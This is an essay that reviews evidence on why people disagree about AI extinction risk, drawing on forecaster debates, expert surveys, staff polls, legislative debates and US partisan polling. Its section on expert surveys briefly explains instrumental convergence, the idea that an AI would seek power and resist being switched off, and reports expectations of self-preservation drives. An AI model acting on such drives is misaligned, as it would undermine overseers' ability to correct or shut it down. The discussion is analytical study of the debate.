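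The difference in priors appears to extend beyond AI. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear war and pandemics, and Karger suggests that people differ in how fragile they think the world is. Little's proof implies that if a motive shaped those priors long ago, the debates could not have revealed it.

Distrust of long arguments is easier to check, because a person can apply it consistently or only when it suits her. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical cases for catastrophe, saying that reality usually proves such theories wrong. This would look motivated if they accepted equally long arguments for conclusions they liked, but apparently they didn't. The median sceptic gave only a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, compared with 43% in the concerned group, and the highest forecast among the sceptics was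 below the lowest in the concerned group. Most people would welcome such growth, although the participants disagreed about whether it would make catastrophe more or less likely.

Superforecasters also expected less change than experts on the tournament's climate questions, even though the change would have been welcome. Experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The superforecasters' caution made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

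## Studies of people who argue about AI risk in their work

The researchers, company staff, campaigners and legislators who argue about AI risk at work have more to lose than the sceptical forecasters, most of whom did not earn their living from AI. If Little and Nunnari's finding that arguing a side biases people's reading applies to professionals, they should be among the most affected. Nobody seems to have given them an order test. The evidence about them comes from surveys, transcripts and voting records, which show what they believe and say but only indirectly show why.

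### What AI experts know about the arguments

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and how well they knew technical terms. Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that people overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

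About 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since someone who puts p(doom) at 2% can think that people who put it at 50% are exaggerating and still want colleagues to work on the problem.

Many of these experts barely knew the basic ideas of AI safety, such as instrumental convergence. This is the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gain power and to preserve itself, since it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. Field writes in his abstract that 21% had heard of this idea, but his detailed results imply a higher share. In those, 21% knew it well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little.

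Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. Experts who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But that 15% is only three or four people, and the group probably included most of the safety researchers, who nearly all rejected the statement. Without them, the figure would be roughly 20 to 25%.

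These experts may also have learned the terms because they were already worried. A sceptic could use Field's reasoning to attribute concern to unfamiliarity with machine learning, because the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with it. People can also accept the idea without knowing the term: 51% of the experts expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI.

The survey also contains some hints of motivated reasoning. Experts who wanted artificial general intelligence soon mostly thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off (an average of 3.4 on a five-point scale), while those who never wanted it built mostly disagreed (1.8). Wanting the technology could have led people to believe it can be turned off, but that belief is also a good reason to want it, so the correlation can't show which came first.

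The evidence on career stakes is mixed. Experts in industry were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, as we would expect if they were protecting their employers. But they were also the least inclined to say that safety work slows progress and wastes time, even compared with safety researchers. Fewer than 20 industry experts took part, so both results are weak evidence.

If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, explaining the arguments should help. Field had participants read one of four short texts, one of which was an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction, and found no significant effect on their beliefs. He thinks people may have been defensive. But only 87 people reached that part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so he could have detected only a large effect, and a few minutes' reading doesn't make someone familiar with a literature. In written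 comments, some participants reasonably objected to extrapolating from trend lines. Another, asked what was implausible in the text, complained that America was imposing restrictions while its enemies caught up. That is an objection to a policy, and it looks more like a motive for rejecting the argument than a criticism of it.

The evidence therefore supports unfamiliarity slightly more than motive as an explanation for why people dismiss AI risk arguments, but this is partly because Field measured familiarity and did not measure what anyone stood to lose. About 10% of the people he emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

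### Disagreements on the Lex Fridman podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse what people on each side argued in nearly eight years of interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. The models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and sorted the supporting premises into five kinds: definitional (what a word means), factual (what is true now), forecast (what will be true), causal (what leads to what) and evaluative (what is good or bad). Human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

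The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. For these pairs, the researchers used the models to look for root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

One pair is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI indefinitely. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly dangerous abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with defensive systems blocking harmful ones much as spam filters block spam. Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more,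 and that humanity could not try again after a failure.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk are about causal premises and forecasts. Only about a ninth are about values, which is evidence against the idea that one side simply cares less about humanity.

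The findings of Koçak and colleagues are not evidence against motivated reasoning. They make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and they note that what people say may differ from how they formed their opinions. On Kunda's account, someone who wants a conclusion builds a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. On a technology podcast, that case would consist of forecasts and causal claims. Speakers do not tell Lex Fridman that they reject AI risk because they own shares. Forecasts are also hard to check, and in Little's model a wish distorts belief most where uncertainty is greatest, so honest uncertainty and bias would both produce disagreement on the same questions.

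Speakers may also leave their values unstated. The models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises because nobody had stated them, and they could easily have missed others. Koçak and colleagues reply that the long debates between forecasters also revealed little moral conflict, although participants had weeks to state their values. The method can detect disputes about values, since about a third of the disagreements over AI companions were evaluative.

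### What Anthropic's staff expect

Company staff differ from the public in what they know, who they are and what they stand to gain. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared a survey of Anthropic's employees with one of American adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the August surveys covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, and the public's figure rose to 44% in another survey in September.

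Anthropic employees and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought current systems could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten employees expected AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

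Employees may simply have better information. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working about six hours for every hour worked by an employee. TecnoAndroid objects that if privileged access explained the gap, the groups should also disagree about the present. That is a good objection to a simple version of the explanation, but employees may know more about how fast AI is improving than about what it can do today. Someone who has watched several generations of models arrive will expect faster progress, even if they agree with others about what AI can do now.

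Selection probably matters as well, since people who expect AI to stall seldom apply to Anthropic. The surveys asked about eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans who had never tried AI tools, 28% expected AI to manage at least seven by 2030, compared with 56% of regular users at work and 96% of respondents at Anthropic. Using AI may raise people's expectations, or people with high expectations may use it more. Cause and effect were also hard to separate for familiarity in the nanotechnology surveys.

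A third possibility is that employees' interests influenced their expectations. Anthropic sells AI, and when it ran the survey it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so employees who owned shares had a financial reason to hope for rapid progress. But over half of employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, a less comfortable prospect. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar among employees and the public. The two groups therefore seem to reason alike from different expectations about AI's abilities. This fits the information and selection explanations well, but the link would also be similar if a motive had affected only those expectations.

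Surveying employees on their first day and again a year later would help separate selection from information. To help identify the effect of having a stake in AI, researchers could compare employees who own many shares with those who own few, or survey people who use AI agents just as heavily at companies that don't sell them. Even if a stake raised employees' expectations, those expectations could still be right. The superforecasters had no comparable stake in AI, and they underestimated its progress.

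None of this evidence establishes p(doom). An employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery may be thinking of cures for cancer, systems nobody can control, or both. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told Robert Wiblin that the public's wariness and AI insiders' optimism are "night and day". Self-interest could explain this optimism, but so could selection, because people who fear a technology are less likely to spend their careers building it.

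### Accusations against both sides

Some critics accuse AI companies of playing the danger down to avoid regulation, and others accuse them of playing it up to advertise their products. Both groups could find support in Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors before it sells shares. iDNES.cz's *Naše technologie je pro lidstvo existenční riziko. Společnost Anthropic míří na burzu*, a Czech article that cites Reuters, reports in its headline that the company calls its technology an existential risk. The article adds that Anthropic thinks AI could change the economy more than electricity or the internet did. But companies also list dangers in a prospectus so that investors can't later sue them for hiding anything. A company would print the warning whether it was sincere, boasting or following legal advice, so the warning is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

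The two accusations can't both treat a company's statements as proof of self-interest. A critic who takes a warning as a sign of self-interest should take the absence of a warning as a sign of sincerity, just as Tom should have become more worried if the company heads had said nothing.

Costly actions are better evidence than statements, though people can dispute that evidence too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a reply to a critic by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head. Amodei listed decisions that included delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China, and conceded that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions were expensive and doubts that any was a scheme, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced some of them.

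Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* is less charitable. In 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. It dropped the promise in February 2026, the month it raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said such a commitment made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The writer considers that reasoning sound and admits that the dates don't prove the valuation caused the change. A company could have dropped the promise either to protect its growth or because it had honestly reconsidered.

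Critics likewise accuse safety organisations of depending on alarm, because donors give less to prevent a disaster that looks unlikely. A personal essay, *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, describes a non-financial motive. The writer, who works in mathematics and computer science, already had wealth, respect and enjoyable work, but also wanted cosmic significance, which a career spent saving humanity from AI would provide. People seldom volunteer such motives, so the admission is more credible than an opponent's accusation. But people are often wrong about why they believe something, and someone who has come to distrust an old belief may look for a bias to explain it.

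*Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, an excerpt from a 2018 draft, focuses on biases that might lead AI researchers to underestimate the danger, such as an illusion of control. It also covers the opposite error, exaggerating the danger and losing the technology's benefits, but treats this as less urgent because AI researchers were well funded and generally optimistic.

Any of these charges is easy to reverse. A researcher accused of protecting her grant can reply that her accuser is protecting his shares, and neither motive bears on whether people can control advanced AI. Motives do matter when a listener has to rely on someone's word, but even then, discovering a motive should only cancel the speaker's testimony. Suppose a woman who puts the risk at 10% hears a warning from a safety group, gives it a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves to 25%. If she then learns that the group would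 have issued the warning whatever the evidence, the ratio becomes 1 and she should return to 10%, but no lower. If the group also gave her an argument that she can check herself, she should still give that argument the weight it deserves.

### Herd's case that bias compounds

Seth Herd studied bias in intelligence analysis before he moved to AI alignment in 2022. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, he argues that everyone is biased, including himself. People may lean towards optimism because they hope for a bright future, or towards pessimism because they see themselves as farsighted and willing to face doom. He thinks bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence. Experts develop reliable intuitions in fields with stable patterns, plenty of practice and quick feedback, such as chess and firefighting, but AI risk doesn't provide quick feedback.

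Herd reviews several experiments that bear on people who know a subject well. In one, Taber and Lodge timed people reading political arguments. Those with the strongest beliefs and the most knowledge spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments against their own side, mostly finding fault with them. A Bayesian might also spend longer on opposing arguments if they knew more objections to them.

Another experiment is harder to explain without motivated reasoning. Dawson and colleagues gave people a puzzle in which they had to look for a counterexample to a rule. About 15% solved the ordinary version, but about 50% solved it when the rule implied that they might die early or supported an unflattering stereotype about them. Nearly everyone would like the extinction claim to be false, so many people probably test it harder than the claim that AI will cure diseases.

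Herd's main argument is that people are biased at several steps, usually in the same direction, so the effects compound. They choose how to frame a question, then select, evaluate and remember evidence, and they rely on trusted people who have done the same. In most experiments the bias at any one step is modest, often around 10%. Herd expresses each bias as a factor that multiplies the odds.

| Step | Factor for a typical thinker | Basis |
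|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 1.25 | Guess |
| Selecting evidence | 1.9 | Review of many experiments |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | Rough estimate from experiments |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | Rough estimate from experiments |
| The same four steps among trusted people | 1.25 × 2 × 1.12 × 1.1 | Mostly guesses |

The product is about 9, which Herd reduces to 6.6 because the biases don't always favor the same conclusion. Someone whose evidence justified 50% would end up at about 87%. For a more careful thinker who reads both sides, he estimates a factor of 2.3, which gives about 70%.

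These figures are mostly illustrative, as Herd stresses. Without the factors for trusted people, the typical thinker ends up at only about 70%. The factor for selecting evidence is also questionable. It comes from experiments in which people were nearly twice as likely to choose material they agreed with, but reading twice as many articles on one side doubles the odds only for someone who forgets that she chose them that way.

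In the forecasters' debates, the concerned group's median odds of catastrophe started at about 333 times the sceptics'. By Herd's numbers, two typical thinkers with opposite biases would differ by a factor of only about 44, and two careful ones by about 5. Bias alone could produce the whole gap only if the forecasters resembled Herd's worst category, motivated people in an echo chamber. But the forecasters had spent weeks reading their opponents' arguments.

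Herd accuses both sides of motivated reasoning, so nobody can respond by saying he accuses only his opponents. But accusing both sides also gives readers no reason to think the danger is greater or smaller than they had thought. He advises them to be less certain, which matters most to people whose estimates are close to 0 or 100%.

### State legislators and four partisan triggers

Legislators have to take positions on AI in front of their own party. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 American states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. The study covered everyday uses of AI and did not address extinction.

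Democratic and Republican legislators agreed on general questions but disagreed on specific ones. Among Democrats, 76% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, as did 70% of Republicans, and the parties did not differ significantly in how many wanted to start regulating immediately. However, 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight, and 51% of Democrats but 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed its benefits. These percentages are rough, because only about 2% of the legislators invited took part.

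Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that could cause a partisan split: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy area the bill falls into.

| Debate | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, software that assesses defendants before trial | Make information about the software public | Unanimous |
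| Illinois 2019, AI analysis of job interviews | Tell applicants and get their consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois 2021, AI selection of job applicants | Report applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Test for discrimination and report the results | Party-line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Pause new purchases by police and schools | Republicans divided |

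The Idaho bill originally required proof that the software was free from racial bias. When opponents disputed that such bias existed, supporters started talking about transparency instead, and the bill passed without the requirement. In Colorado's insurance debate, civil rights and consumer groups were on one side and insurance associations were on the other, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the limits on facial recognition, and some lawmakers who had vocally opposed the insurance bill voted for the limits.

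Automatic partisan reactions could explain this pattern, but so could differences in values. A Republican who dislikes burdens on business can support a notice to job applicants and oppose compulsory racial statistics without distorting any evidence. The bills also differed in content as well as presentation, and the study covered only bills that became law. In a cleaner test, researchers would give legislators the same bill with randomly chosen descriptions of the problem. They would also ask the legislators what they believe, because a legislator may vote with her party while privately disagreeing.

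The Idaho case also shows that a motive doesn't refute an argument. The American Bail Coalition, whose members lose business when software helps defendants go free without bail, strongly supported the bill. Its complaint that nobody could see how the software reached its scores was still a good one.

Applying the four triggers to extinction risk involves some guesswork. Extinction by AI is a new problem that neither party owns, which should limit division. But campaigners often propose licensing, treaties or a ban, and legislators split more over strict measures like these. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about forecasts and causes could become conflicts of identity. A few bitter votes might be enough to start that shift.

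### Appealing to partisan audiences

Campaigners have to decide how much to use party politics. In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, spoke to the National Conservatism conference in Washington. He listed five harms he expected from superintelligent AI, starting with extinction. He spent most of the talk on the other four (damage to education, work, marriage and religion) because he had found many people strangely unconcerned about extinction. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate, and described most American AI developers as liberal atheists.

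Miller thought the talk went well, and conservative media followed up, but nobody measured whether listeners changed their beliefs. If Kahan is right about identity protection, hearing the case from a fellow conservative should make it easier for conservatives to consider without feeling disloyal. But the talk also gave listeners reasons to be hostile to AI that have no bearing on whether it could kill everyone. A listener who raises his p(doom) because AI developers look down on his religion is still engaging in motivated reasoning, though from a different motive.

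Miller also told the audience that people who know more about AI generally have a higher p(doom). When a critic asked for evidence, he narrowed this to people who know more about AI risk and safety. Field's survey weakly supports the narrower claim but not the original one, since the most concerned experts knew slightly less about machine learning.

garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a LessWrong post from 30 November, argues that campaigners worry too much about partisan allies. On this view, a politician who takes up a popular cause becomes more popular and does the cause no harm. The post cites Donald Trump's retreat on tariffs after intense partisan criticism, and right-wingers who dislike Bernie Sanders but agreed with him when he opposed Flock surveillance cameras. It recommends supporting groups on the right as well.

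This is an opinion backed by a few chosen examples, and Trump may have had other reasons to retreat. Little and Nunnari's experiment gives some reason for caution, because party endorsements clearly affected support for ballot measures. But few people had firm views on those measures, whereas garrison is writing about causes that are already well known and popular. The state debates are another reason for caution, since bipartisan support survived best where sponsors avoided issues that already divided the parties. However, five votes are too few to establish a general rule.

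An experiment that attributed AI warnings to politicians from different parties would need to measure both support for regulation and estimates of extinction risk, or p(doom), because a partisan politician who backed an AI bill might win votes for it while driving Democrats' and Republicans' estimates further apart.

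## Opinion polls and the changing party divide over AI

In the United States, Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did, but Democrats now worry more. The best record of the change comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked Americans six times how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. People can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the share who were more concerned, counting independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

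| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

The 2021 survey used slightly different wording, according to the notes that Pew Research Center publishes with its questions.

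Between December 2022 and August 2023, concern about AI rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. ChatGPT had come out about two weeks before the December survey, so many people learned what a chatbot could do between the two surveys. Opinion should move like this if people in both parties learn the same thing and weigh it the same way. Since then, concern has fallen by 10 points among Republicans and risen by 10 among Democrats. The national figure doesn't show this split, since it was 52% in both 2023 and 2026.

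The share of Republicans who were equally concerned and excited about AI rose from 31% to 40%, while the share who were more excited than concerned barely changed, from 9% to 10%. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but it didn't change significantly among moderates in either party.

People switching parties, rather than changing their minds about AI, could explain some of this change but not much. For departures alone to bring Republican concern down from 59% to 49%, about one in five Republicans would have had to leave the party, and all of those who left would have had to be more concerned than excited about AI.

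The divide is also small. In the 2026 survey, party accounts for only about half of 1% of the variation in whether people are more concerned than excited. A study by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. All the characteristics in the study's statistical model together explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

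### Did people follow their leaders?

If motivated reasoning explains the divide, partisans adopted their own side's view after the parties took positions. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 as a supporter of rapid AI development. Worrying about AI then put Republicans at odds with their president and gave Democrats another reason to oppose him. Party endorsements shifted people's views of ballot measures by several points, so a president's enthusiasm could plausibly shift feelings about AI.

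The timing fits this fairly well. Between 2023 and 2026, the gap between the parties swung by 20 points, from 13 points more concern among Republicans to 7 points more among Democrats. Ten of those points came between August 2024 and June 2025, when Trump was elected and took office. He revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day. Another 6 came in the following year. The other 4 came before August 2024, while Biden was still president. In July 2024 the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, but few voters read platforms, and a 4-point change could partly be chance.

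Republican politicians did not give their voters a consistent message, though. Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill originally included a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium and that the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In July 2026, Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported by Daily Sabah, only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. These figures don't suggest that the public had a firm party line to follow, although people can still take a cue from a president without thinking highly of his party's policy.

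The clearest disagreement between national politicians came after the last Pew survey, in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race. This disagreement can't explain the reversal Pew recorded in June, but it may have widened the divide since. At the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said it was developing too fast, in response to a similar question from the Associated Press and NORC.

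We would expect a fall of that size among Republicans, with little change among Democrats, if Republicans were following Trump. But the two polls may not be comparable. Only 1% of YouGov's respondents said AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8% in the later poll. Either opinion on this also changed, or the surveys differed in a way that affected the answers. Asking the June question again in the same survey would show which explanation is right.

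### Confidence in whoever governs

A Bayesian could also change her mind about AI when the president changes, because how well AI turns out depends partly on who regulates it. In May 2023, under Biden, 59% of Republicans were not confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, according to a Fox News poll reported in Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*. CBS News reports that under Trump, the people who doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI are mostly Democrats and independents, while Republicans are divided.

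Suppose two women, a Republican and a Democrat, agree that AI has a 30% chance of making daily life worse if the government manages it well and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Each thinks a president from her own party is 70% likely to manage it well and a president from the other party 30% likely. With her own party in office, her estimate is

$$0.7\times 30\% + 0.3\times 60\% = 39\%,$$

and with the other party in office it is 51%. A change of president therefore moves them 12 points in opposite directions, even though neither has changed her view of the technology at all.

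This also explains why Republicans were the more worried party under Biden. Democrats' concern rose by 5 points up to June 2025 and by another 5 in the following year, which would fit the idea less well if the whole change had to happen at once. But people may need time to see what a government does.

But each woman's confidence in her own party could itself be motivated. In Little's terms, it could be an auxiliary belief that she adjusts to protect her core belief that her side is the good one. Her motivated reasoning would then be about the parties, and her reasoning about AI would be sound given what she believed about them.

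The polls can't separate whether voters' worry about AI follows their leaders or depends on their confidence in the government, because each party's president has so far taken roughly the position that his voters' confidence would predict. A Republican president who wanted to halt AI development could provide a test. Republicans who follow their leaders should then become more worried, while those whose worry depends on confidence in the government should stay calm.

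### Jobs, data centres and the meaning of "AI"

Another explanation is that respondents now interpret the question differently. In 2021 they might have taken "the increased use of AI in daily life" to mean voice assistants, while in 2026 they could take it to mean losing a job or having a data centre built nearby.

In Pew's surveys, the gap between the parties reversed on jobs as well as on concern about AI. In August 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. By June 2026, the Republican share had hardly changed, at 68%, while the Democratic share had risen to 75%. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. In the same survey, 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed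 new data centres in their area.

Democrats have also become more worried about AI's effects on the environment. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about these effects, up from about half in 2025. About four in ten Republicans shared that concern. A Democrat who already cared about the climate could dislike a new industry that uses a lot of electricity without a cue from anyone.

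The figures on jobs are harder to explain this way, because whether AI will reduce employment is a question of fact and members of both parties live in the same economy. Democrats may do more of the office work that AI can already handle, which would give them better reason to worry. Comparing Democrats and Republicans in the same occupation would show how much of the gap this explains. If most of the gap remained, different sources of information or party loyalty would be more likely causes.

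The movement among strong liberals and conservatives could reflect either motivated reasoning or Bayesian updating. They have the most invested in their side and follow political news the most, so motivated reasoning could lead them to adopt their leaders' views sooner than others do. But following the news also makes them the first to learn anything else about AI, so they could be updating on that information instead.

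Greater knowledge alone can't explain why liberals and conservatives would move in opposite directions. A Bayesian account must also assume that they read different news or trust different people. Suppose a liberal and a conservative both start at 50% on whether AI will harm workers, and both learn that Trump is promoting AI. The liberal thinks Trump favours whatever suits large companies, so she gives the news a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and her estimate rises to 60%. The conservative respects Trump's judgement on the economy, so he gives it a ratio of 0.7 and his estimate falls to 41%. Moderates who hadn't heard the news, or had no strong opinion of Trump, wouldn't change their estimates. The result would look much like Pew's, as it would if the liberal and the conservative had simply sided with their groups.

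### Has belief in extinction divided too?

Pew asks about AI in daily life, which someone can dislike without thinking AI could kill everyone. Several other polls have asked about a threat to humanity. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported one by YouGov, and Gizmodo reported one by Reuters and Ipsos. Eichen and colleagues ran another at the University of Massachusetts. In March 2026, YouGov asked about technology in general. Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 adults in September 2026, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results by how people voted in 2024.

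| Poll | What people agreed with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI threatens humanity | 60% (Biden voters) | 70% (Trump voters) |
| YouGov, August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% |
| University of Massachusetts, April 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
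| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% (Harris voters) | 61% (Trump voters) |

The wording varies too much to compare percentages between rows, but each row still shows which party was ahead. Republicans were ahead in both 2023 polls and Democrats in all three later ones, so the reversal doesn't seem to be confined to jobs and data centres.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the best single comparison. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. A change in what people think of as "AI" is a poor explanation for this shift, because respondents were asked specifically about AI ending humanity.

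A simple version of the motivated account has trouble explaining conservatives' answers. If they had been following Trump, their concern about extinction should have fallen, as conservative Republicans' general concern about AI did in Pew's surveys, but it stayed at 44%. However, AI systems improved greatly over those three years, and their makers repeatedly issued warnings. If that evidence should have made everyone more worried, conservatives were resisting it. Their unchanged concern could mean that they had no motive to play down the risk, or that such a motive cancelled out what they had learned.

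Differences in trust could produce the same pattern. In the first round of its message testing, Engagious cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. If liberals treat such warnings as evidence and conservatives treat them as sales talk, each new warning will make liberals more worried but won't change conservatives' views. The poll figures don't show why conservatives are less inclined to believe these three men.

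"Concern" is also an imprecise measure. A woman who puts the chance of humanity ending at 1% may say she is "very" concerned because the outcome would be so bad. Someone who dislikes AI for other reasons may give the same answer to express that dislike. Pollsters could reduce the problem by asking for a percentage every year and reporting the results by party.

People who say that AI threatens humanity are often more worried about people misusing it than about losing control of it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

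Most people don't seem very invested in the question either. The Argument (2026), the magazine that ran the poll Jain reported, found that 25% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't list AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% both expected extinction and treated AI as a priority. Few people would probably lose friends over a belief that affects the rest of their politics so little, so they have less reason to defend it to protect their identity.

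### Partisan beliefs and partisan policies

Partisanship could affect people's policy preferences without changing their beliefs about the danger, and in 2023 it seems to have done roughly that. Trump voters were 10 points more likely than Biden voters to say that AI threatened humanity. But in the Fox News poll of the same month, 70% of Trump voters and 82% of Biden voters wanted the federal government to regulate AI. Trump voters were less keen on regulation, presumably because of older views about government.

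By September 2026 belief and policy pointed the same way. The Politico figures allow a closer comparison.

| | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause AI development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue AI development | 31% | 40% | 28% |

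The first three rows add up to the 63% of Americans who saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, notes that the same people were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and that Trump voters in particular wanted to keep the lead.

The groups differed by 11 points in belief and by 14 points in support for a pause. If each group had about 700 people, both gaps have a margin of error of around 5 points, so we can't safely say that one is larger. We can still estimate how much of the policy gap comes from belief. If everyone who saw at least a moderate risk wanted a pause and nobody else did, the belief gap would produce an 11-point policy gap. More realistically, if 65% of the people who saw that much risk wanted a pause and 20% of the others did, national support would be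 48%, which is about right, and the difference in belief would account for only 5 of the 14 points.

Something else would have to explain the other 9 points, and concern about China is an obvious candidate. A Trump voter may think that an American pause would let China build the same systems with fewer precautions. He could then rate the risk as high as a Harris voter does and still reasonably oppose a pause. He would give the same answers if he had taken his view of China from Trump, or picked it because it lets him agree with Trump.

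The party gap tends to appear when a question mentions a cost or a particular remedy. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that most Democrats and most Republicans agreed. But Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats gave more to limiting environmental harm. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that two-thirds of Americans thought the government had done too little about AI, with hardly any difference between the parties. State legislators likewise agreed about AI's risks but divided over formal regulation.

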